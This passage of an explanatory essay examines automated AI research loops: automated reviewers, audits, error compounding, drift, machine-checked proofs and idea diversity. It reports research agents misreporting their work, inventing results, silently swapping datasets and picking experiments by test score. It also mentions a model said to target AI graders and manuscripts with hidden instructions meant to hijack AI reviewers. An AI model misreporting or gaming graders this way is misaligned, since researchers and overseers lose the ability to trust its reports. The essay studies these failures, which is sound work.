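where the exponent γ differs from person to person. Suppose one expert with a reliability of 0.9 prefers product A, and two experts with a reliability of 0.6 prefer product B. If γ is 1, B wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If γ is 3, A wins by 0.729 to 0.432, because the best expert now outweighs the other two together. If γ is 0, every expert counts the same. A large γ therefore reproduces the first starting theory and a γ of 1 reproduces the second.

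The later result here contains the earlier ones. The prediction error of the best theory also fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth. Part of that fall is to be expected, because Jagadish and colleagues measured the error on all the experiments in the run, and only the last theories had been fitted to all of them. But the new theories also beat the old ones on studies that AutoCog hadn't seen. In another setting, with ratings on a scale, AutoCog proposed that people respond less and less to each extra point. Jagadish and colleagues confirmed this prediction in a preregistered study with new participants.

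A language model familiar with the psychology literature might still have written down the same formula in one go after seeing all the data. Simulations provide better evidence that the cycles matter. In these, AutoCog had to work out a strategy that the researchers had programmed into artificial participants. Five cycles were enough for textbook strategies and for some odd ones, such as alternating between the two options. AutoCog needed 20 cycles to find theories that behaved like the two most unusual strategies, where the model's training would have helped it least. One of these strategies was to go against the majority of experts.

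## Can a loop judge its own papers?

A loop working on a scored task can decide what to keep by comparing scores. When a question has no score, someone has to read each paper and decide whether later agents should rely on it. In a fully automated loop, another language model does this. In Station, for example, an automated reviewer decides which papers enter the archive.

If the reviewer accepts a bad paper, later agents may build on a false result. If it rejects a good one, they'll have to make the discovery again or do without it.

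### The same accuracy with opposite errors

Lu and colleagues checked The AI Scientist's automated reviewer against real conference decisions. The reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and receives only the finished PDF, not the code or the experimental logs. It writes five reviews, then merges them into one verdict by acting as an area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions.

The test papers came from ICLR, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. The results for 2025 papers are the cleanest because the model's training data ended before then. For the human comparison, Lu and colleagues used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. A human "error" here means that the two committees disagreed.

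| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for accepted papers and one for rejected papers. The automated reviewer gets 83% of the accepted papers and 48% of the rejected ones right, while human reviewers get 48% of the accepted papers and 83% of the rejected ones right. Their balanced accuracy is therefore the same, but the automated reviewer is far more lenient.

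It also beats the humans on the F1 score (0.67 against 0.49), which combines the share of good papers a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. But F1 favors lenient reviewers. ICLR had accepted 44% of the 2025 test papers, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 0.61.

Leniency matters more when good papers are rare. Suppose a loop writes 100 papers, only 10 of them are good, and the error rates stay the same. The automated reviewer would accept about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones, so 15% of the archive would be good. Reviewers with the human error rates would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, which would raise that share to 24% but leave out about half of the good papers.

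The leniency is probably easy to fix by raising the acceptance threshold. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the automated reviewer and the humans each rank the accepted one higher about 65% of the time. With a stricter threshold, the automated reviewer might behave much like a human committee, although Lu and colleagues point out that it and the humans judged different papers.

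A bigger problem is that all these papers had human authors. Agents' papers can contain faults that are much rarer in human papers, such as the randomly generated accuracies in AgentRxiv. A reviewer that sees only the PDF is unlikely to notice them.

### What changes when reviewers see the code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a set-up called ResearchArena. Three coding agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

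The researchers first submitted the agents' papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a tool that reads only the manuscript and scores it on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Papers by the Claude Code agent averaged 5.45. Human papers submitted to ICLR 2025 averaged 5.59 if accepted and 5.34 if rejected, so Claude Code's papers scored like ordinary submissions to a top conference.

But those figures also show that the tool distinguishes poorly between accepted and rejected papers. Its scores for the two groups differ by 0.25 points, while the human reviewers' scores differ by 1.52. This comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped determine which papers were accepted. Still, when Zhang and colleagues read the tool's reviews and classed each one as an acceptance or a rejection, the tool had accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

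Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and result files. The average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers and by 0.42 for those by Codex, the GPT-5.4 agent, leaving both at around 4.5. These reviewers also had different instructions from the Stanford tool, so access to the code may not explain the whole drop.

The text-only tool scored Codex's papers 0.61 points higher in fields that need graphics chips, such as computer vision, than in fields that don't. But reviewers who could see the code scored the two groups almost the same. Zhang and colleagues think the agents write more polished papers in these well-established fields, where the experiments are also harder to run correctly.

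Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper by hand:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Papers that don't match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Claude Code got the best scores on text, but its papers were about six times as likely as Codex's to misreport what the agent had done. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons with methods it had never run.

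Codex was much more honest, but it often ran a small experiment and called it a pilot study. Running Codex again on faster chips didn't help. Both kinds of automated review also gave papers credit for reporting negative results openly, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength. A loop that used such a reviewer could fill its archive with honest papers about small, failed experiments.

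The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Newer models may well do better, but a text-only reviewer would be a poor way to test this.

### Faults that don't show in the paper

Some faults are harder to detect than an invented number. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four such faults in The AI Scientist-v2 and in Agent Laboratory, an earlier system by Schmidgall, Moor and others. They made up a task so that the models couldn't have seen it in training. In this task, a program has to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles".

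To test for the first fault, choosing easy benchmarks, the researchers gave each system a list of 20 datasets and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across levels of difficulty, but when the researchers added the best known score for each dataset to the list, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

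The second fault is data leakage, which means letting information from the test data into training. Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers, so a method without leakage should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system leaked test data into training. But in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the dataset or made up its own, and in four of those runs it reported scores of 97% or more. The finished papers didn't always disclose the change of data.

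They also found no sign that either system deliberately picked flattering metrics, though the choices were often arbitrary. When one metric came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs.

The fourth fault concerns how the systems judge their own experiments. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments in which the same one was best on the training, validation and test data. Validation data is set aside for choosing between methods. They then reversed the test scores, so that the worst experiment on the other data had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never picked that experiment before the swap but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

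Choosing a candidate by its test score has the same effect as reporting the best of forty equally good methods. Some of the winner's score is luck, and no unused data is left to check it against. A reader of the paper would see only the one good result, not the other candidates.

Luo and colleagues tested how much a reviewer needs to see by giving a language model equal numbers of faulty and sound projects. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The researchers had planted many of the faults by editing the code and logs, so some may have left no trace in the paper, though the same can be true of real faults.

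Even when it could see everything, the model flagged 30% of the sound projects and missed 22% of the faulty ones. In a batch of 100 papers with 10 faulty ones, it would flag about 35, only 8 of them faulty, so using it to filter an archive would have thrown out a lot of good work. It was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

### Writing for an automated reviewer

Newer systems use automated review while they're still writing the paper. In ScientistTwo, one agent criticises each draft, another runs extra experiments to answer the criticism, and a third decides whether the paper is good enough or needs more revision. Nam and colleagues report that the finished papers scored higher on average than accepted papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025.

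Those scores came from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Zhang and colleagues found gives accepted papers only slightly higher scores than rejected ones. The scores may also be circular, because if a system revises its papers until one language model scores them highly, other language models will probably give them high scores too. The extra experiments may have made the papers better, but these ratings can't show whether they did.

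The same worry applies to the agents themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", whether or not the user wanted that. This is one person's impression, but one would expect this behavior from a model that had learned to satisfy automated graders. People also try to game AI reviewers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites manuscripts with hidden instructions meant to hijack them.

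An audit that re-runs the code gives better evidence than a reviewer's rating. If the code produces the reported score again, the agents didn't invent that number while writing the paper.

*ScientistOne* (2026) ran an audit like this on 15 papers from each of five systems. It could reproduce only 5 of the 12 scores it tested from The AI Scientist-v2. In four of the seven failures, the model that wrote the paper had been given results from every stage of the search and reported the best one, although it came from a different version of the code. Only 5 of that system's 15 papers described a method that matched the code, but all 159 references were real. ScientistOne's own papers passed almost every check.

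An auditor can't detect luck by re-running the code, though, because a lucky method will get the same score again on the same questions. The auditor has to test the method on new questions.

### Which parts of the judgement can a program take over?

Much of what goes wrong in agents' papers is a matter of fact and not of opinion. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) lists checks of this kind. An auditor can compare every number with the raw result files and every setting with the code, and can look up each cited paper to see whether it exists and supports the claim. Put in order from the most mechanical to the least, the questions about a paper look roughly like this:

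| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the code produce the reported number? | Running it again |
| Do the cited papers exist? | A database search |
| Does the result hold up on new data? | A new experiment |
| Does the code do what the paper describes? | A language model that reads both, with some errors |
| Do the cited papers support the claims? | A language model that reads them, with some errors |
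| Do the experiments support the explanation? | Expert judgement, and sometimes another experiment |
| Is the result worth building on? | Expert judgement |

The checks in the upper rows would have caught most of the fabrication in ResearchArena. All of them except the new experiment take little work compared with the original research, and a paper can't pass them through better writing.

Mechanical checks can also contain errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems with numerical tests written by scientists. Experts who examined those tests found contradictory instructions, reference answers that nobody could reproduce, and tolerances so tight that correct programs failed. An archive that relied on such tests would lose some good results, but a person can find and repair a bad test.

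On a scored task, the checks in the upper rows are nearly enough for a loop to judge its papers, because a better method is one with a higher score that holds up on new data. When a question has no score, those checks can remove fake papers, but the loop still has to choose among the honest ones.

### Choosing between honest ideas

Researchers call the ability to make that choice "taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models have it, using proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

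The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. It's about 55 of the 92 pairs, and random guessing would do that well about 4% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested many models, so the best one could have reached that score by luck. They found that almost all of the models were within the margin of error of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

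Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answer the same question, the models seem to give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable had enough time to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web.

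An agent's own proposals may be especially hard for such a judge to assess. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared ideas from six language models with papers that researchers went on to publish. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the models' ideas closest to the human ones on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. A judge that gives too much weight to presentation would therefore overrate the models' ideas.

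People aren't very good at this either. Researchers in the TASTE study agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they talked. The 77% applies to pairs chosen because someone had felt strongly and seen a large difference, so it would be lower for typical proposals. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one rejected about half of those the other accepted. No reviewer could predict such noisy decisions very accurately, so the automated reviewer's 66% may be close to the maximum.

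Human reviewers make mistakes too, which is a good reason not to demand perfection from a loop's reviewer. But human errors are partly independent, since the second committee at NeurIPS had different people on it. Five reviews from one model tend to reflect the same preferences, so averaging them removes some random variation but leaves the leniency in place. Using models from several companies would help a little, if they don't all prefer the same things.

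Automated reviewers may be more useful for criticizing papers than for deciding which ones to accept. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A loop could require an agent to answer each objection with an experiment, as ScientistTwo does, and then use the mechanical checks to decide whether to accept the paper.

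A loop could also put off judging which papers are important. Human scientists find this out partly by trying to use the papers, often years after peer review. The loop could admit every paper that passes the checks, then rank papers higher when later agents reproduce their results and use them.

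## Do errors build up from cycle to cycle?

An automated reviewer's mistakes can compound when later agents build on the papers it accepts. Basic probability gives a rough estimate of how severe this could become.

Let s be the share of drafts that are sound. Let a be the chance that the reviewer accepts a sound draft, and b the chance that it accepts an unsound one. Out of all the drafts, a share sa are sound and enter the archive, and a share (1 − s)b are unsound and enter it too. The sound share of the archive is therefore

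sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this formula to medicine. In his version, *a* is a study's power (its chance of detecting an effect that exists) and *b* is its false-positive rate.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 drafts are sound. The error rates of The AI Scientist's reviewer, and those of the human committees at NeurIPS, then give these results:

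| | Automated reviewer | Human error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts accepted, out of 20 | 16.6 | 9.6 |
| Unsound drafts accepted, out of 80 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| Sound share of the archive | 29% | 41% |
| Chance that three accepted findings are all sound | 2% | 7% |
| Sound share after one successful replication | 86% | 92% |
| Chance that three replicated findings are all sound | 65% | 78% |

A replication here is a new experiment that confirms 80% of sound findings and 5% of unsound ones.

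Using odds, as Pauker (2005) recommended in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, makes it easier to see why replication helps so much. The odds that a finding is sound start at 1 to 4, and each check multiplies them by a/b. That factor is about 1.6 for the automated reviewer (0.83/0.52), 2.8 with human error rates, and 16 for the replication.

If the loop replicated every draft and reviewed none, the odds that a draft it kept was sound would therefore be 4 to 1, or 80%. It would keep 16 of the 20 sound drafts, compared with only about 13 when it uses both checks. Review mainly reduces the number of drafts the loop has to replicate, from 100 to 58.

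### What the calculation assumes

The biggest assumption is that a conference accepts sound papers and rejects unsound ones. Conferences also reject sound papers for being dull or badly written, so the reviewer may be better at spotting unsound work than it appears from these figures. It could also be worse, because when Luo and colleagues planted faults in agents' projects, a language model that saw only the paper did no better than guessing. A reviewer that did no better than guessing would leave the sound share at about 20%.

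The 20% figure is also illustrative. If half the drafts were sound, 61% of the automated reviewer's archive would be sound, and three accepted findings would all be sound 23% of the time. In ResearchArena, the share of papers with misreported code or results ranged from 5% for one agent to 77% for another, so the choice of agent could matter more than the choice of reviewer.

The calculation also treats errors as independent. If the same bug affects several papers, they tend to be right or wrong together, which raises the chance that all three are sound. But shared errors make replication much less useful. Suppose the replicating agent repeats the fault behind one in five unsound findings, for instance because it uses the same broken dataset, and confirms those findings 80% of the time. It would then confirm 20% of all unsound findings instead of 5%, and the share of confirmed findings that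 are sound would fall from 86% to 61%. So it's better if a different model, working from different code, does the replication.

Finally, a result can be correct even if something it builds on contains an error. An agent may borrow a method from a paper that wrongly explains why the method works, and find that it works anyway. If the method doesn't work, the failure may expose the error. The chance that the new result is correct may therefore be much higher than 2%, which is the chance that all three foundations are sound.

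Critics have also questioned the formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, argue that Ioannidis's model treats every study, even a meta-analysis, as weak evidence, so its pessimistic conclusion is partly circular. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that the model also assumes every hypothesis is either true or false. But an agent's claim that a prompt adds eight points of accuracy could be partly right, because the prompt could improve accuracy by a different amount.

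Still, findings in some fields have looked about as unreliable as the formula predicts. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

### Ten agents with the same idea

False findings can also become more common when many agents test the same idea, a problem Ioannidis described for teams of scientists. Suppose again that one idea in five is right, and that an experiment has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If one agent tests each idea, 80% of the positive results are true. If ten agents test each idea separately, and the archive keeps a finding whenever at least one of them gets a positive result, only 38% of the findings it keeps are true. Nearly every correct idea gets through,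 but so do 40% of the wrong ones, because each has ten chances to succeed by luck.

This is easy to fix in a loop because the software can record all ten results. Most wrong ideas that got a positive result would then have one success and nine failures on record.

### How a false claim becomes a fact

A community normally tests an important claim more than once. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, built a model to find out when this repeated testing fails to weed out false claims. In the model, researchers repeatedly test one claim and publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their belief in the claim after each publication, without allowing for unpublished results. When belief gets high enough, say 99.9%, the community treats the claim as a fact and stops testing it.

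If tests have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a published positive result multiplies the odds that readers give a claim by 16, and a published negative result divides them by 4.75. In 1,000 tests of a false claim, about 50 come out positive by chance. If researchers publish all of these but only 5% of the 950 negative results, readers see about 50 positive results and 48 negative ones. Each pair of one positive and one negative result multiplies the odds by about 3.4, so readers who start at even odds would usually accept the false claim as fact after about a dozen publications.

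With these error rates, belief in a false claim tends to fall with each new paper if more than about 9% of negative results are published. Below that rate, demanding more evidence doesn't help, because each extra paper raises belief in the false claim on average. True claims are almost always accepted as fact in the model, so nearly all the risk is of accepting false ones.

Real publication rates can be close to that point. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive studies appeared in print as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies appeared as negative. Another five negative studies appeared as positive.

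The break-even point also depends on whether researchers report their error rates honestly. If the true false-positive rate is 25% but readers believe it's 5%, the break-even point is 59% according to the formulas. The AI Scientist-v2 often picked the experiment with the best test score, which would raise the true rate above what readers believe.

In the model, negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance, because they're more surprising. This makes false facts much rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

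A research loop could record failed experiments better than human scientists, who often leave them unpublished because writing them up takes time and journals don't want them. A loop can save every result automatically, but whether its archive leans towards false positives still depends on how it filters what it saves. AgentRxiv's filter probably favoured high accuracies, while some automated reviewers reward negative results, so not every archive will have this bias.

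Selection can also act on researchers. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled laboratories that publish more when they put less effort into each study, but get more false positives as a result. The laboratories that publish the most are the most likely to have their methods copied. Over time, effort falls and false findings increase, even though nobody in the model sets out to cheat. Replication slows this down but doesn't stop it.

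A loop that copied its most productive agents could end up the same way. Suppose a careful agent writes 20 papers, all sound, and a careless one writes 100, of which 10 are sound. The AI Scientist's reviewer would accept about 17 papers from the careful agent and 55 from the careless one. Even if the reviewer had human error rates, it would accept 20 papers from the careless agent and 10 from the careful one. A loop would have to select agents by something other than their number of accepted papers, such as the number of their findings that replicate minus a penalty for those that don't.

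### Drift along a chain

A loop can also gradually drift from its question without making any false claim. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, give the example of an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and ends up working on prompt-engineering benchmarks. Each step looks reasonable at the time. They also describe agents that keep retrieving the same cluster of papers that cite one another. They propose that the software show the agent its original question at regular intervals and flag searches that stray too far from it. The paper presents an argument without measurements, so it doesn't establish how common such drift is.

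Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured a simpler kind of drift. One copy of a language model received a human-written text, such as a scientific abstract, and produced a new one from it. The next copy received only that new text, and so on for 50 steps. The instruction was either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers used six models and 20 starting texts, with five chains for each combination, and automatically scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

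To see whether different texts ended up in the same place, they fitted a straight line to the scores:

final score = I + s × initial score.

If s is 1, the differences between the starting texts stay the same. If s is 0, the starting text has no effect on the expected result. For values in between, repeating the process moves the score towards I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor with strength 1 − s. With I = 0.4 and s = 0.2, for example, texts that start at 0 and 1 end at 0.4 and 0.6, closer to the attractor at 0.5.

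Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Toxicity fell to almost zero very quickly. The attractors were weakest when the model had to preserve the meaning and strongest when it could continue the text freely. They also differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

A model's first output was also a poor predictor of a chain's final output. On one task, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's texts were much less toxic.

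If this carries over to research, a loop with a broad instruction such as "find something interesting" should drift more than one with a narrow question. But these are small or old models, and the scores measure style, not truth. A straight line can also hide what happens to individual texts. With the two Llama models, the texts' positivity scores split into two groups instead of settling at one value. Above all, nothing in the chain could contradict a model's output, whereas a research agent runs experiments, and a surprising result can force it off its usual path.

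### Replacing the data or adding to it

Something similar can happen when a model learns from another model's output. Perez and colleagues mention studies in which each model trained on text from the one before. In some of these chains, outputs narrowed towards the most likely ones and unusual ones disappeared, which researchers call model collapse.

Whether errors build up depends largely on what happens to the original data. Suppose you measure the heights of n people to estimate the average. You then make up n new heights scattered around your estimate, throw away the old ones, estimate the average again, and repeat. If the heights in every round have variance σ², each round adds a random error with variance σ²/n. After k rounds, the variance of the total error is kσ²/n, so with enough rounds the estimate can end up any distance from the true average.

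If you keep all the data instead, the k-th batch is only 1/k of the pool, so its error moves the average by only 1/k as much. The total variance is then

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. After 100 rounds, the typical error is 10 times its original size if you replace the data, but only 1.3 times if you add to it.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. They also trained language models, and again performance got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it accumulated alongside the real data.

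An archive of papers normally accumulates, which is the safer case. Most loops also leave the language model unchanged, so it can't lose rare ideas the way a retrained model can. Experiments also bring in new information from outside, unlike the made-up heights.

But keeping old papers in the archive only helps if the agents read them. If each agent reads only the latest few, the effect is the same as deleting the rest. A loop that keeps summarising its own summaries has the same problem. Adding to the data also doesn't remove an error that was there from the start. If the original measuring tape in the example was two centimetres short, keeping every measurement would preserve the mistake.

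### When a program checks every step

In formal mathematics, a proof must pass a computer check to enter the archive. Mathematicians or agents write the proof as code, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, however well written it is.

Machine-checked proof allows chains of reasoning too long for an ordinary reviewer to check reliably. Han Yangmei (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports on FormaTheoria, a system from a team based mainly at Tsinghua University that formalised four theorems, each building on the one before. The last theorem rests on a network of 30,298 statements, whose longest chain of dependencies is 458 levels deep. If each level independently had a 99% chance of being right, the whole chain would have about a 1% chance of being right. If each of the 30,298 statements independently had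 a 99.99% chance, there would be about a 5% chance that all of them were right.

The best-known example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, according to Anthropic's account of the project. They proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. This is an unusually large amount of cumulative work for a research loop.

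But a proof checker alone wasn't enough. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to the shared platform introduced in *Prove2Me* (2026), where many people's agents can formalise mathematics together. The platform maps which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem so that other agents can find it. About 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof still came from the failed attempts.

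Lean doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended, so an agent could define a term wrongly and then prove something true but irrelevant. This is easy to rule out for Fermat's theorem, because if the final statement expresses the theorem correctly and Lean accepts the proof, a bad definition in the middle can't make the result false. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

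Without a proof checker, errors can remain in published mathematics, as they did in the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote a Lean version in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more significant.

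The most substantial error involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. According to the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the formal proof avoids the problem by taking a different route.

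Human mathematicians had been building on a flawed proof, yet the work built on it held up. This qualifies the 2% figure, because experts often have good reasons to believe a result beyond the written argument for it. It's less clear that a loop's flawed findings would also turn out to be true, because a mathematician who writes a bad proof usually understands the subject, whereas some of AgentRxiv's results came from random numbers.

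These projects also had a great advantage over open-ended research, because the agents could follow proofs that people had already worked out. And no checker like Lean exists for the claim that a network forms plans or that a prompt improves reasoning.

### Do agents reuse what they store?

A checked archive contains only correct results, but agents still have to use them. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) introduced a system meant to reuse lemmas, the small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to bigger ones. One part of the system proves competition problems with the help of lemmas from a library. Another part proves new lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more general. The proof assistant Isabelle checks the results. The library grew to 22,532 entries, many of which the paper described as broadly applicable.

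Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked the published logs for how often this happened. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6%, were available to the prover in the attempts that solved a problem. One appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Counting lemmas by name, to allow for small edits, raised the number of reused lemmas to six.

They then gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass from one problem to another. On a sample of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer. The sample is small, but the result suggests that most of the benefit came from working on each problem for longer.

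They found the same thing in TroVE, a system that builds a library of Python functions for solving mathematics questions. Across 3,201 questions, its agents reused a stored function in a correct solution three times. On three of the four subjects they tested, the system did better without its library.

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, a follow-up with newer models, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) looked for looser kinds of reuse, such as copying a lemma and changing parts of it. They found that the prover did adapt lemmas in this way, but each lemma tended to help with only one problem. One attempt by LEGO-Prover used about 6 times as much computing as one by a simpler method without a library, and about 14 times as much with o3-mini. On a tenth of the test problems, o3-mini solved 27.8% with LEGO-Prover and 19.4% with the simpler method when both had 50 attempts. When both had the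 same computing budget, LEGO-Prover solved 15.3%.

Any claim of cumulative progress needs this comparison with independent attempts, and LEGO-Prover failed it. That may be partly because competition questions are deliberately varied, so a lemma from one may be of little use in another. In the Fermat project, by contrast, the agents usually proved a theorem because the plan required it for something else, which helps explain why they used 97% of what they proved.

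A more recent system, *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has had better results with a much smaller library. It alternates between two stages. In the wake stage, it tries to prove a set of training problems and collects the intermediate results. In the sleep stage, it groups similar results, uses a language model to propose a more general lemma that covers each group, and keeps the lemmas it can prove. When the library is full, it drops the lemmas it has used least, which keeps the total below 100.

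The researchers built a separate library for each area of mathematics from 100 training problems, then tested the system on unseen problems. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, DreamProver solved 181 of 303 problems in inequalities, number theory and combinatorics. Hilbert, an earlier system that also breaks problems into parts but keeps no library, solved 136 with the same model. Across all the tests, DreamProver used 48% fewer tokens. Xujie Si, who co-wrote both of the sceptical studies, also co-wrote the DreamProver paper, so the team presumably knew which problems to check for.

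The comparison with Hilbert doesn't isolate the library's effect, because the two systems differ in other ways. The token savings also appear to cover only the test problems, so the library would have to help with enough new problems to offset the tokens used to build it.

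## Do the ideas run out?

A restart frees an agent from its earlier reasoning, but the new session runs on the same language model. Even if the agent keeps escaping what Cai and colleagues call idea basins, the model may have only a limited number of them. Once the archive covers them all, more restarts would add nothing new.

### Two hundred ideas out of four thousand

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find this limit. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, such as how better prompts could make language models more factual. Each request included ten related papers and the titles of all previous ideas, with an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

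To count repeats, they used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and it's close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. An idea counted as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. By this rule, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off as the run went on.

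Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated an AI model's best ideas as more novel than those of 49 human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out either a model's idea or a human's. Once carried out, the human ideas scored higher than the model's on many measures.

### How large is the pool?

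Suppose the model picks each idea at random from a pool of S equally likely ideas. One draw misses a particular idea with probability 1 − 1/S, so n draws all miss it with a probability of about e^(−n/S). The expected number of different ideas after n draws is therefore

S(1 − e^(−n/S)).

4,000 draws would almost certainly find every idea in a pool of 200, and about 982 of the ideas in a pool of 1,000. Finding only 200 therefore suggests that the pool holds about 200, in which case another million draws would add nothing.

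A second result doesn't fit a pool of 200 equally likely ideas. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, used the same software to generate 500 ideas per topic and got 138 different ones, whereas such a pool should have given about 184. Their topics were different, so the comparison is rough, but a model that produces some ideas much more often than others would explain the gap. Suppose there are 133 common ideas and 10,000 rare ones, and one draw in 60 lands on a rare one. Then 500 draws give about 138 different ideas and 4,000 draws give about 200, which matches both results with a pool about fifty times as large. Such a model would still have new ideas after using the common ones, but it would need about 60 attempts to find each one.

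The similarity threshold weakens the estimate further. Imagine a model that never repeats itself, but whose ideas share a topic and a template, so that any two of them have a 1 in 200 chance of scoring above 0.8. Each new idea has to avoid a false match with every idea before it. The hundredth has a 61% chance of counting as new, and the thousandth less than 1%. If the false matches are independent, the expected total is

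1 + 0.995 + 0.995² + …,

which comes to 200. The count alone therefore can't distinguish a model with 200 ideas from a model with an unlimited supply. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting pairs of ideas, but they could easily have missed an error that affects one pair in 200. The threshold can also err in the other direction, because two descriptions of the same idea may score below 0.8 if the wording differs enough.

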